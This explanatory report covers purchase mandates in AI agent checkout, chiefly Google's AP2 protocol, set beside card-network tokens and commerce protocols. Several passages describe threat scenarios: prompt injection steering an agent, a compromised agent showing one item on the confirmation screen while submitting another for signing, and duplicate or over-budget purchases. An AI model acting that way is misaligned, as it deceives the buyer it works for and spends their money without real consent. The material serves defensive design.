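# Purchase mandates and human confirmation in AI agent checkout

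## Why payments by AI agents need a new form of approval

An AI shopping agent is software, built on a language model, that looks for products, fills a cart and completes the purchase with a buyer's money. Since the spring of 2025, card networks, payment firms and AI companies have published ways for such agents to pay. All of them require the buyer to approve something, which may be a finished cart with a total price, a list of conditions that a later purchase must meet, or just a spending limit. The designs also differ on when the buyer approves, on whose screen, and on what proof of the approval is kept. The proof matters because a card payment can be reversed weeks after the sale.

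### One pair of running shoes, bought twice

A buyer shopping for running shoes on a shop's website looks at the pictures, picks a grey pair in size 42 for $92, notices that shipping adds $6, types in their card details and clicks "buy". The shop, or merchant, hands the payment to a payment processor, a company that turns the order into a message card systems can read. The message travels over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the card issuer, the bank that gave the buyer the card. The issuer checks the account and looks for signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment. If something seems odd, it can first send a step-up challenge, an extra check in which the buyer must prove who they are, for example through a prompt in the banking app.

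If the shoes never arrive, or the buyer says a stranger used the card, the buyer can complain to the issuer, which can reverse the payment through the network. This reversal is called a chargeback. The merchant loses the money, and often the shoes, unless it contests the chargeback with evidence that the sale was valid, such as the order record, the delivery address, or a successful identity check.

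A buyer can now ask an AI agent to make a purchase. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) gives the sample request "best running shoes under $100". The first specification of AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in 2025, describes a harder case, in which the buyer asks for a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 and then leaves. In the simplest arrangement, the agent opens the shop's website in a browser, fills in the saved card details and presses the buy button. The card issuer then receives much the same message as when a buyer checks out without an agent, with the same card number and address, and the message may not show that no person looked at the page.

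### What one click used to do

A click on "buy" at the end of an ordinary checkout did four jobs together, and nobody had much reason to separate them.

When a person paid online, the login, card details or banking-app prompt authenticated them, meaning it checked who they were. Within a few minutes, the same person clicked the button to pay. That click authorized the payment, meaning it gave permission for that particular payment. (Card firms also use "authorization" for the card issuer's approval, which is separate from the buyer's.) The click also settled the choice of product, since the buyer had seen the options and preferred, for example, the grey shoes to the blue ones. It also left evidence for a later dispute.

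When an agent places the order, authentication, authorization, product choice and evidence are affected to different degrees. Authentication is weaker than it looks, because a saved card or password works for any person or software that enters it. The buyer still gives authorization, but in a one-sentence instruction, perhaps a month before the purchase. If the buyer said "under $100" and the agent finds a pair of shoes at $95 with $9 shipping, it is unclear whether the instruction covers them. The choice of product passes almost entirely to the agent. I think evidence weakens the most. A merchant's checkout log is as complete as before, but it now shows only that some software had the cardholder's details, where it used to support the conclusion that the cardholder had seen the shoes and wanted them.

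A confirmation step, in which the buyer sees the purchase and accepts or refuses it before payment, solves much of this problem. The buyer looks at the shoes and the total and approves with a fingerprint, so a single act again provides authentication, authorization and evidence. But the buyer regains only part of the choice, because they accept or refuse one pair that the agent picked out of hundreds, without having seen the others. If the buyer instead approves conditions in advance, they give permission before the agent chooses, and may be asleep when it does.

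Card systems already process payments when the buyer is absent. A gym charges its members every month without asking them to approve each payment, and Mastercard (2025) built its tokens for agents on technology already used for recurring expenses and subscriptions. But a subscriber has chosen the merchant and the service in advance, and usually knows the price. An agent may settle all three at the time of purchase, so a subscription agreement is a poor template for purchases by agents.

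### The three questions in AP2

Google's case for a new protocol starts from the same observation. Payment systems, according to AP2's documentation, assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, and three questions have no answer in those systems once an agent starts the payment:

- Authorization: how can anyone verify that the buyer gave the agent authority for this particular purchase?
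- Authenticity: how can the merchant know that the agent's request reflects what the buyer really wanted, free of errors and of details the model made up?
- Accountability: if the purchase is fraudulent or wrong, who answers for it? The candidates include the buyer, the agent's developer, the merchant, the issuer and the payment processor.

Google's diagnosis, "cannot answer", also promotes the remedy it was proposing, but other bodies describe the gap in similar terms. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its work on passkeys (login keys that replace passwords), writes that today's infrastructure offers limited support for authority delegated to software, lasting consent in machine-readable form, and verifiable evidence of what the buyer intended. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), from the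 payments news site PYMNTS, says more concretely that merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what the consumer authorized an agent to do. A buyer could therefore give clear instructions that the issuer never sees.

Passkeys and banking apps already verify the buyer's identity tolerably well, and none of AP2's three questions concerns it. The FIDO Alliance (2026) also asks how a shop can tell software acting for a real, authenticated customer from software that merely pretends to. AP2's first specification offered only a short-term answer, which was for each company to keep lists of approved agents by hand.

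### What a signature, a hash and a token can settle

The designs rely on a few technical tools, and it helps to know how far each one reaches.

A digital signature is a value that software computes from a document with a secret key. In AP2's first specification, the key is typically stored in protected hardware on the buyer's device, and the buyer authenticates before using it. A matching public key lets anyone check the signature without learning the secret key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed the document and nobody has altered it since.

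A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents using a fixed method. The same order always produces the same hash, while changing the price from $98 to $99 produces a quite different one. If the method is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second order with the same hash as the first. If the buyer's payment approval contains the hash of the shoe order, anyone can later check that the approval belongs to that order and that no one has changed the cart. AP2 builds its mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy or pay, from components such as hashes.

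A scoped token stands in for the card number and works only within set limits. The payment company Stripe, which built ChatGPT's first checkout with OpenAI, issues a token that is valid for one merchant and one cart total. For the shoes, that means $98 at this shop. A thief can't use a stolen token anywhere else, and the agent never handles the real card number. Visa and Mastercard give the agent its own 16-digit number, which is linked to the buyer's card and can't be used by any other agent. The buyer decides when the number becomes active, what the agent can buy and how much it can spend. PYMNTS's *Visa, Mastercard, PayPal Fuel Agentic AI Commerce Boom* compares this to a credit card with parental controls.

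The token limits how much can go wrong, and the signature and hash make a fixed record of what the buyer approved. None of them prevents an order for the wrong shoes at the right price from the right shop. Suppose the buyer mentioned having wide feet, but the agent lost that detail. The screen shows grey running shoes, size 42, $98, and the buyer glances at it and approves. The shoes don't fit, even though the signature is valid, the hash matches and the token works.

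That example is awkward for one of AP2's stated principles, that payments should rest on "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". Non-repudiable means that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. Here, the buyer cannot deny approving a text. Whether the text matched what they wanted depends on how it was written and whether they read it carefully, and cryptography cannot verify either. For authorization, the signed record is still a real advance over a checkout log. It also helps with accountability, within limits, because AP2's first specification aims to supply evidence that payment networks can use to work out who is liable, but leaves the liability rules to the networks.

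### The designs so far

The main proposals arrived within about a year of each other.

- 29 April 2025: Mastercard announced Agent Pay, under which registered and verified agents pay with tokens and the buyer controls what they may purchase.
- 30 April 2025: Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Visa's *Find and Buy with AI* (2025) describes tokens in place of card details, with spending limits and conditions that the buyer sets.
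- 16 September 2025: Google announced AP2. Version 0.1 supported purchases with the buyer present. It described a signed record for purchases in the buyer's absence but put full support for them on the roadmap.
- 29 September 2025: OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common language for agents and shops, together with Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the United States buy single items from Etsy sellers inside the chat.
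- 11 January 2026: Google published the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. It runs from product search to order management and, according to Handa and Gupta (2026), in *Under the Hood*, is compatible with AP2.
- 28 April 2026: Google released AP2 version 0.2, with support for payments in the buyer's absence, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance.

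These six systems address different problems. The two commerce protocols mostly govern how an agent and a shop exchange information about products and orders. AP2 governs the record of approval, and the card networks' programs govern the credential used to make the payment. A single purchase could in principle use a commerce protocol, AP2 and a card network's program together.

The list does not show that OpenAI changed course twice. In March 2026 it concluded that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, and it let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on product search, as OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. Shopify merchants' customers then completed purchases on the merchant's own store, in a browser inside the app, where they again clicked to buy. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI returned to payments by agents with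 ChatGPT Wallet, initially for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, identifies the check as Face ID, the iPhone's face recognition.

### AP2's move to the FIDO Alliance

Google's donation of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance changes who decides what an approval has to contain. Google's stated aim, in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, is to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates that post to 28 April, the day of the FIDO Alliance's own announcement. Mastercard contributed a companion framework, Verifiable Intent, which it had developed with Google. PYMNTS's *Mastercard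 Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reported on the framework when it appeared in March. According to Kaushik, AP2 defines how the parties create and share a record of the buyer's intent, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove that intent to one another.

Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance's working group on payments. A second group, on how people delegate actions to agents, started with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Firms with competing products therefore now share the drafting. The alliance describes the two contributions as a starting point for its members to review and develop, so the eventual FIDO standard may well differ from the published version 0.2 of AP2.

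A signed record alone doesn't track an agent's total spending. If a buyer allows an agent $300 a month for sports gear, the shoe shop sees its own $98 sale but not what the agent spent elsewhere, so somebody has to keep the running total. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the card industry's EMV specifications, published a draft framework on 1 September 2026 for "Intent Services", a shared layer where the parties to a payment could register and look up what the buyer had authorized. The framework is aimed particularly at budgets and recurring purchases, but also covers what happens after a sale. EMVCo took comments until the end of that month and presented the draft as groundwork for possible specifications.

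Buyers seem more reluctant to let an agent pay than to let it shop. In figures from PYMNTS's research arm, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, while 37% would let it authorize payments. These figures measure stated willingness, and habits may change quickly once people use the products. Still, this reluctance helps explain why companies advertise a check at every purchase. Each check takes a little of the buyer's attention, and buyers who delegate more shopping must respond to more of them. Approving conditions once is less work, but that approval covers products, such as shoes, that nobody has yet seen. This raises the question of how much approval each design leaves with the buyer, and whether that approval remains meaningful.

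## Approving a finished cart

A buyer can approve a purchase after the agent has finished the cart and the merchant has fixed the price. AP2 records this approval as a closed mandate, a signed permission tied to one finished cart and one amount. (An open mandate lists conditions for a cart that does not exist yet.) Since version 0.2, each purchase needs two closed mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the buyer is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that move the money.

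### From cart to receipt

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, the credential provider and the trusted surface. The credential provider is the wallet or other service that holds the buyer's cards and releases a token for a payment. The trusted surface is the screen on which the buyer sees and approves a mandate. One company may play several or all of these roles.

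In the "human present" flow, the buyer is available when the cart is ready:

1. The buyer asks for shoes, and the agent exchanges messages with a merchant until it has a cart.
2. The merchant draws up the checkout, a file with the items and the total, and signs it.
3. The agent fetches the buyer's payment options from the credential provider and picks one.
4. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
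5. The trusted surface displays them. The buyer authenticates, for instance with a fingerprint, and agrees.
6. The trusted surface has both mandates signed and returns them to the agent.
7. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a token, sometimes after consulting the card network.
8. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the cart as it now stands, then starts the payment.
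9. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The issuer can still decline the payment or send a step-up challenge at the end, as with any card purchase.

This flow requires so many signatures because the agent carries nearly everything in it. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a language model reads and follows as an instruction. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker. The agent drafts and delivers the mandates but has no access to the key that signs them, so it can lose or withhold an approval but can't edit one. All verification has to run in ordinary code, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to customers.

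The designers consider existing web security sufficient when the trusted surface communicates directly with the merchant's ordinary web systems, and they concede that a traditional checkout can often replace the human-present flow. A closed mandate is worth its complexity mainly when an agent acts as an intermediary between the buyer and the merchant, or when someone will later want the mandate as evidence.

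The *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which adds these mandates to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), requires the company running the agent to verify the merchant's signature on a checkout before showing it to the buyer. This prevents the buyer from considering a price the merchant did not offer. Once both sides have agreed to use mandates, neither may fall back on an unprotected checkout.

### The 199-dollar shoe

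The worked example in AP2's documentation is a pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" in women's size 9, sold by "Demo Merchant" for $199 with standard shipping and 30-day returns. The merchant writes these details into the checkout and signs it. Software then computes a hash of the whole signed file, a 43-character string beginning "NivWhuqf", and both mandates contain that hash.

| | Closed Checkout Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate |
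|---|---|---|
| Who verifies it | Merchant | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Field with the hash | `checkout_hash`: NivWhuqf… | `transaction_id`: NivWhuqf… |
| Other contents | The signed checkout: one pair, $199, shipping and return terms | Payee Demo Merchant, 19,900 cents, card ending in 4242 |

The sample shows a purchase made while the buyer was absent, so the agent signed these two mandates with its key, based on open mandates approved earlier. The fields and the hash work the same way when the buyer is present.

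If the merchant's system raises the price to $219 after the buyer has approved, the checkout gets a new hash, but the Checkout Mandate still contains the old one, NivWhuqf. The merchant must compare the mandate with the latest checkout and refuse to complete the order. UCP's error code for this is `mandate_scope_mismatch`, which means the mandate belongs to a different checkout. The agent can't fix the mismatch by writing the new hash into the mandate, because that would invalidate the signature.

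An attacker might take the Payment Mandate for the shoes and try to use it to buy $199 headphones from the same shop. The payee and amount would both be correct, so a token limited to one merchant and one total would allow the purchase. But the `transaction_id` belongs to the shoe checkout, so the payment processor can detect the swap. Detecting such swaps is the main thing the hash adds to the scoped tokens that card firms already had.

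The hash protects only what the merchant wrote into the checkout, and AP2 leaves those contents to the commerce protocol. The shoe checkout printed in the documentation has no delivery address, although AP2's 2025 specification included the destination among the details a cart approval should lock in. If the address stays outside the checkout, someone could redirect the parcel without changing the hash.

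Matching hashes show that both mandates refer to the same checkout, but not that their prices match, because the Payment Mandate has its own amount field. The credential provider may see 19,900 cents in that field without ever seeing the cart. Version 0.2 requires the payment processor to check that the payment credential is "appropriately scoped" to the checkout. It doesn't explicitly require a comparison of the two amounts, but a sensible implementation would make one.

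AP2 tells merchants to use a signature method that includes a random number, which protects the buyer's privacy. A card network receives the hash but does not need to know what the buyer bought. If the hash depended only on the order, a curious company could hash every likely order from the shop's catalog until one matched. Because the hash also covers the signature, two identical orders for the gold shoe get different hashes, and this guessing no longer works. UCP notes that AP2's documents are inconsistent on this point, since AP2's security guidance accepts any signature method if the checkout itself contains enough unpredictable data.

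A hash also changes if software merely reorders two fields in a file, even though the purchase is the same. A mandate may pass through several companies' systems and be needed in a dispute months later, so UCP has everyone convert the data to one standard layout before signing. AP2 advises companies to store the mandates in their original encoded form. An investigator can then recompute the hash from the stored checkout, compare it with both mandates, and confirm that each receipt refers to the right mandate. According to the specification, the mandates can then serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That wording overstates what the checks establish, which is which data someone signed, because what the buyer saw depends on how the screen displayed that data.

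### The Cart Mandate of 2025

In version 0.1 of AP2, the main record of a finished cart was the Cart Mandate. It listed the buyer and seller, the payment method, the items, the destination, the final amount and any refund conditions. The merchant created it and signed first, as a promise to fulfill the order. The buyer then signed it too, according to the specification's definition. A separate Payment Mandate signaled to the card network and the issuer that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

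The specification's sample cart, for a $120 pair of Nike Air Max 90, does not fit this definition. It has the merchant's signature but not the buyer's, and its `user_signature_required` field is set to false. However, the purchase flow in the same specification sends the buyer to a trusted device surface to confirm, and the device then produces a signed statement. The false value therefore probably does not carry its literal meaning, that the shop will sell without the buyer's approval.

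A more likely explanation is that the buyer's signature was stored elsewhere. *Security Inconsistencies Between Specification and Implementation in Mandate Design*, a bug report on AP2's code, points out that the code's Cart Mandate had no field for a buyer's signature. The buyer instead approved the Payment Mandate, in a field called `user_authorization` that included the cart's hash, so one approval covered both records. In the sample code, this "signature" was only the two mandates' hashes joined by an underscore. It used no secret key, so it could serve as a placeholder in a demonstration but not as proof.

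The field may also have had less to do with signatures than its name suggests. In *a2a-ap2*, a third-party software library that reproduces the 2025 data types, the field in the same place is called `user_cart_confirmation_required` and is described as recording whether the merchant requires confirmation before purchase. If the two fields mean the same thing, a value of false means that the merchant did not require confirmation, though the buyer may still have given it. The two explanations are compatible, and together they fit the sample better than the literal reading does. This remains an inference because the 2025 specification does not define the field.

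Because of this ambiguity, a merchant that kept only a Cart Mandate like the one in the sample could prove its own offer but would need the matching Payment Mandate to show that anybody had accepted it. Version 0.2 separates the offer from the acceptance. The merchant's offer is now the signed checkout, and AP2's guide to the two protocols describes UCP's version of it as the functional equivalent of the old Cart Mandate. The buyer's acceptance has its own signed record, the closed Checkout Mandate, which the merchant receives and can keep. The Payment Mandate, previously a notice to the card network, is now the permission to pay.

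### Whose signature is it?

AP2's documentation speaks of "user-signed" mandates, but the key that signs them need not belong to the buyer. The protocol allows two models.

In the user credential model, a bank or card network issues the buyer a digital credential in advance, along with a secret key that stays in the buyer's wallet app. At checkout, the wallet displays the purchase, asks the buyer to authenticate and signs with that key. The merchant checks the signature and confirms that the credential comes from an issuer it trusts. The merchant needs no relationship with the agent's developer, and the buyer can use the same credential with many agents. This check proves that the key attached to the buyer's credential signed these exact terms, but the merchant must still trust the issuer's assurance that the wallet never signs without asking the buyer.

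The trusted agent provider model needs no credential. The company that supplies the agent displays the mandate on its trusted surface, obtains the buyer's agreement and signs with its own key, which UCP's version keeps on the company's server. According to UCP's documentation, the merchant trusts that the company's signature "implies user consent". The merchant learns only that the company vouches for the buyer's agreement. The shoe sample, AP2's main example, appears to follow this model, since the key that signed its open mandates is named "agent-provider-key-1". The agent's key signed the closed mandates, so the example contains no key belonging to the buyer.

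The two models differ in what a merchant can prove if a buyer denies having approved the $199 shoes. With a user credential, the merchant can produce a signature that the agent's provider could not have made alone, as long as the key stayed in the wallet. With a trusted provider, a software bug or break-in that gave the agent access to the signing key would produce mandates that look exactly like genuine ones. AP2 forbids providers from letting the agent access that key or use it without the trusted surface, but a merchant can't see whether a provider complies. The provider also has a stake in the dispute, because its own agent may have caused the mistake.

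A provider's signature still has value. A large company with a contract, good records and a reputation to protect may be a better guarantor than an obscure wallet, and merchants already rely on such companies for much else. The provider model is also easier to launch, since buyers need nothing beforehand. It becomes more work for merchants as the market grows, because each one has to decide which agent providers to trust. AP2 also lets a provider issue user credentials itself, which combines the two models and brings back some of the conflict of interest.

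Neither model lets a merchant treat a valid signature as sufficient by itself. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, explicitly requires the merchant to validate the buyer's credential or trust the provider responsible for the trusted surface before treating a mandate signed through that surface as the buyer's authorization. Agreement on whom to trust is still not close. Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of who is really behind an agent's transaction, and how anyone would confirm it, remained unresolved.

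### Whose screen is it?

AP2 requires the trusted surface, the screen where the buyer approves the purchase, to be "non-agentic": ordinary code must handle all its communication and pass none of its processing to a language model. Otherwise, an attacker's text could lead a model to show the buyer one purchase and submit another for signing.

The rule restricts the type of software, but not who owns it. AP2's examples of a trusted surface include a separate wallet, the card issuer's app, a phone's operating system, a browser, and a part of the shopping agent's own application that runs on ordinary code. A panel that slides up inside a chat app can qualify, but a chat message reading "Shall I buy these for $199?" cannot if the language model wrote it. Both may appear in the same app, and few buyers will know that only the panel can qualify.

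A trusted surface can mislead users even if it runs only ordinary code. Aviv and colleagues assume that no language model runs the surface, but they list faithful display of the mandates as a separate security requirement, which an implementation may fail to meet.

An example in AP2's documentation shows why a wallet should compare the confirmation screen with the mandates. An agent asks the wallet to approve the purchase of an "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" for $150. One part of the request supplies the text for the confirmation screen, with the merchant's name, the amount and a small table listing the rabbit. The other part holds the Checkout and Payment Mandates, with the checkout hash and an amount of 15,000 cents. The two parts agree in the example, but the agent assembled both, so a compromised agent could leave the rabbit on the screen and put a different $150 item in the mandates. If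 the wallet displayed the screen text without checking it against the mandates, the buyer would sign for the other item while believing it was the rabbit, and every later hash check would still succeed.

A well-designed wallet would build its screen from the checkout the merchant signed, or refuse to continue if the two parts differed. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the mandates' contents, but lets the surface's builder decide how. When the wallet comes from a bank, this kind of deception requires both a bad agent and a wallet without these safeguards. When one company runs the agent, draws the screen and signs the mandates, the buyer and the merchant depend on how well that company separates those systems.

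Little is known about how real products handle this. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system.

### Red shoes requested, blue shoes signed

Suppose a buyer asks for red shoes and the agent picks a blue pair. The trusted surface displays the cart accurately, and the buyer approves it with a fingerprint. AP2's 2025 specification lists this case as "Mispick, Approved by User" and identifies the signed cart containing the wrong item as the key evidence.

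As in the earlier case of the buyer with wide feet, every check in the flow succeeds, no matter who ends up paying for the shoes. To detect the mistake, the software would need a record that the buyer wanted red, and a closed Checkout Mandate has no field for that. It contains its type, the checkout, the checkout's hash and, optionally, its creation and expiry times.

The 2025 design did a little better on this point. Even a buyer who was present first confirmed an Intent Mandate, a written version of the request, which the agent sent to the merchant. The example in AP2's 2025 message samples is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". An investigator could have compared that sentence with the cart and seen the discrepancy. It would have been weak evidence because, as the bug report noted, the code had no field for the buyer's signature on an Intent Mandate either. The human-present flow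 in version 0.2 drops this step, so the only record of the word "red" is the chat history, if the agent's provider keeps it and is willing to hand it over.

The signature alone does not show whether the buyer noticed the color and accepted blue, overlooked the color, or was never shown it. In the same 2025 samples, the cart is a single line, "Cool Shoes Max", for $120, with no color or size. A buyer who read every word of that cart could not have caught the mistake. The product title of the 2026 gold shoe includes both details, but AP2 leaves such details to the merchant and the commerce protocol.

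AP2's documentation presents the signed Checkout Mandate as a solution to agents that make up details and buy the wrong thing. It is only a partial solution, because the buyer still has to notice the error. Aviv and colleagues similarly conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase matches the buyer's intent if an attacker has manipulated what the agent read beforehand.

A closed mandate shares a weakness with an ordinary click, since a shopper who absentmindedly orders blue shoes has still bought them. As proof of the terms, the mandate is at least as good as the click, and usually better. But the agent's customer did not pick the shoes and may look at the screen expecting to see red ones. A trusted surface could help by displaying the original request next to the cart. For ordinary code to flag the mismatch automatically, someone would first have to turn "red" into a condition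 that the code can compare with the merchant's product data.

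## Approving conditions in advance

A buyer who wants a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100 can't approve a finished cart, because there may be no suitable cart for weeks. For such purchases, AP2 has the open mandate, which lists constraints (conditions that ordinary software can check). The buyer approves the constraints once, and when the agent finds a cart that meets them, it can complete the purchase without asking again. AP2 calls this a "human not present" transaction.

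### From the buyer's signature to the agent's

Open mandates also come in pairs. The open Checkout Mandate limits what the agent may buy, and the open Payment Mandate limits how it may pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes this sequence:

1. The buyer sets the task, and the agent repeats back what it expects to buy.
2. The agent drafts the two open mandates. Both contain the agent's public key.
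3. The trusted surface displays the constraints. The buyer authenticates and agrees, the surface has the mandates signed, and the buyer leaves.
4. Later, the agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
5. The agent writes two closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own secret key.
6. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates, checks one against the other and issues a token.
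7. The merchant receives the token and the open and closed Checkout Mandates, checks the cart against the constraints and starts the payment.

The merchant gets a closed mandate containing the hash of its own checkout whether or not the buyer was present, but when the buyer is absent, the agent signs it. The agent's signature is evidence that the buyer agreed only because the buyer approved an open mandate that names the agent's key. A thief who steals the open mandate can't use it without the matching secret key, because verifiers would reject the resulting closed mandate. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, so nobody can later pair the cart with an open mandate that has looser conditions.

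Conditions can reveal more about a buyer than a cart does. Someone willing to buy the shoes from any of five shops may not want each shop to know about the other four. AP2 therefore lets hashes replace the entries in such lists, and the agent discloses only the entries needed for each check. The price cap is in the Payment Mandate, so a seller doesn't ordinarily learn the most the buyer would have paid, although a merchant that processes its own payments might.

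### The Intent Mandate of 2025

The first specification of AP2 relied on the Intent Mandate for purchases made while the buyer was absent. Its central element was the "prompt playback", the agent's natural-language description of how it understood the request. The buyer signed this text, and the merchant read it to decide whether it could fill the order. The mandate could also include product categories or specific products, refund terms, acceptable payment methods and an expiry time.

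In the third-party library *a2a-ap2*, an Intent Mandate requires a description and an expiry time. Merchants, product numbers and refundability are optional. There is no price field, so a buyer's limit of "under $100" appears only in the description. In March 2026, a GitHub contributor, ravyg (2026), proposed adding a budget field that software could enforce.

The library's tests include AP2's 2025 sample message asking for cool red shoes. The message specifies no merchant, product or price, and its `user_cart_confirmation_required` field is false, which in an Intent Mandate means the agent may buy without further approval once it has met the conditions. The message also requires refundable goods, but it calls that field `required_refundability`, while Google's Python code calls it `requires_refundability`. The library silently ignores the unfamiliar name, so it drops the only condition on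 the goods that code could have checked.

Version 0.2 prevents this kind of loss because a verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed. Each constraint also has a fixed evaluation rule, so two verifiers should reach the same answer without interpreting natural language. But buyers can express less, since no constraint covers refundability or product categories, and the merchant no longer receives the agent's restatement of the request.

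### Ten constraints

AP2 defines two constraints for open Checkout Mandates and eight for open Payment Mandates. The merchant checks the checkout constraints. The credential provider checks the payment constraints, as does the card network if it takes part.

| Constraint | When a purchase passes |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants (checkout) | The merchant is on the list |
| Line items (checkout) | The cart holds the listed products in the listed quantities and nothing else |
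| Allowed payees | The recipient of the money is on the list |
| Amount range | The payment is between the minimum and maximum, in the right currency |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate stays within the maximum |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within any limit |
| Execution date | The payment date falls within a set window |
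| Reference | The purchase traces back to one particular open Checkout Mandate |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation service providers | The company that starts the payment for the buyer is on the list |

The shop appears twice, as merchant and as payee, because different companies check the two mandates and each may see only its own.

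The amount range applies to the whole payment, and there is no constraint on the price of a single item. If a buyer says "under $100" and this becomes a maximum of $99.99, shoes at $95 with $9 shipping fail because the total is $104. The buyer didn't say whether shipping counted and may have meant only the price of the shoes, so the trusted surface should make clear that the limit includes shipping.

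The line-item rule has to cope with alternatives. In the documentation's example, the buyer will take one pair of shoes, in either "Red Style" or "Blue Style", and one pair of socks. The software matches each unit in the cart to one unit on the list. Let R be the number of units on the list, C the number in the cart, and F the largest number of matches it can make. The cart passes only if F = R = C:

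- Red shoes and socks: R = 2, C = 2, F = 2. The cart passes.
- Red shoes alone: R = 2, C = 1, F = 1. The socks are missing, so it fails.
- Red shoes, blue shoes and socks: R = 2, C = 3, F = 2. One pair is left over, so it fails.

AP2 suggests computing F with a maximum-flow algorithm, a standard method for finding how much can pass through a network of limited capacity. The method matters when entries overlap. Suppose one entry accepts red or blue shoes, another accepts only red, and the cart holds a pair of each. A program that assigned the red pair to the first entry would have no match for the second and would wrongly reject the cart. A maximum-flow algorithm would assign the blue pair to the first entry and the red pair to the second.

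A merchant can't add a warranty to the cart as a separate item because the match must be exact, but it can raise the shipping charge as long as the total stays under the cap.

The software compares product IDs and ignores titles, but a buyer is more likely to read the title. In the documentation's mandate for the gold shoe, the title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the women's size 9 appears only in the ID, which ends in `womens_9_0`. If a trusted surface displayed only the title, the buyer would have to approve the shoe without seeing its size.

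Budget and recurrence are the only constraints that require a record of earlier payments. Farigate, a commercial product that checks agents' mandates, records both as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them, though its documentation lists enforcement as planned. If the credential provider doesn't track earlier payments either, nothing prevents an agent from exceeding a signed budget of $1,000.

The documentation leaves some details unclear even for a verifier that keeps count. Payment amounts are in cents, but the sample budget reads 1000.00, evidently in dollars. Software that compared the two numbers directly would refuse a $99 payment because 9,900 is more than 1,000. The opposite mistake is worse. If a wallet writes a $1,000 limit as 100,000 cents and a credential provider reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $100,000. The recurrence rule also requires the limit to be at least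 as high as the "current occurrences" but doesn't specify whether these include the payment under review. If they don't, a limit of 12 allows a thirteenth payment.

Developers can define further constraints by specifying a unique name, a data format and an evaluation rule. Every verifier that receives the new constraint must support it, or the check fails.

### One pair of shoes within the hour

The documentation's full example covers the earlier part of the gold-shoe purchase described under finished carts. The open Checkout Mandate lists one unit of one product and one shop, Demo Merchant. The open Payment Mandate sets a maximum of 20,000 cents ($200), names Demo Merchant as the only payee and refers to the open Checkout Mandate by its hash. Both mandates expire one hour after creation.

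The merchant's checkout totals $199 for one pair with the listed ID, so it passes every check. A total of $219 would fail the amount range check. A pair in another size would presumably have a different ID and fail the line-item check.

The agent can still decide whether to buy, when to buy within the hour, and which card to use, since the example has no constraint on payment instruments. The mandates also don't fix the delivery address, for which version 0.2 defines no constraint. Otherwise, this approval is nearly as specific as approving the cart itself. At worst, a compromised agent could buy the right shoe for a dollar more than the listed price, or possibly send it to the wrong address.

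The agent could also try to buy the shoe twice. The mandate covers one purchase because it has no recurrence constraint. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. Ordinary code on the agent's side has to enforce this rule and protect the receipts from the language model. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject a second, overlapping use, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If a buyer's credential provider skips this check, the buyer depends on the agent company's code to prevent a duplicate order.

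### A thousand dollars on demand

A buyer who wants an agent to handle household shopping could combine a $1,000 budget and a limit of about $100 per payment in one Payment Mandate. The documentation shows these limits in separate snippets. The buyer could also set the recurrence to `ON_DEMAND`, which appears to require no particular interval between payments. The agent would then have standing authority, which is permission to make several future purchases without a new approval for each.

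With a $100 cap on each payment, the agent needs at least ten payments to use up the $1,000 budget. The documentation's sample range has a $10 minimum, which would limit the total to 100 payments. Without a minimum or a limit on occurrences, one signature could cover any number of payments. The credential provider adds up the payments as they come in. If the agent has spent $940, a request for $70 fails because the total would reach $1,010, while a request for $60 passes and uses up the budget.

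The agent now chooses which products to buy, when to buy them and, unless the buyer lists payees, which shops to use. The constraints cap each payment, but they don't stop the agent from placing three $100 orders at the same shop within a minute. Setting the frequency to `DAILY` would prevent this, but it would also block a legitimate second order that day.

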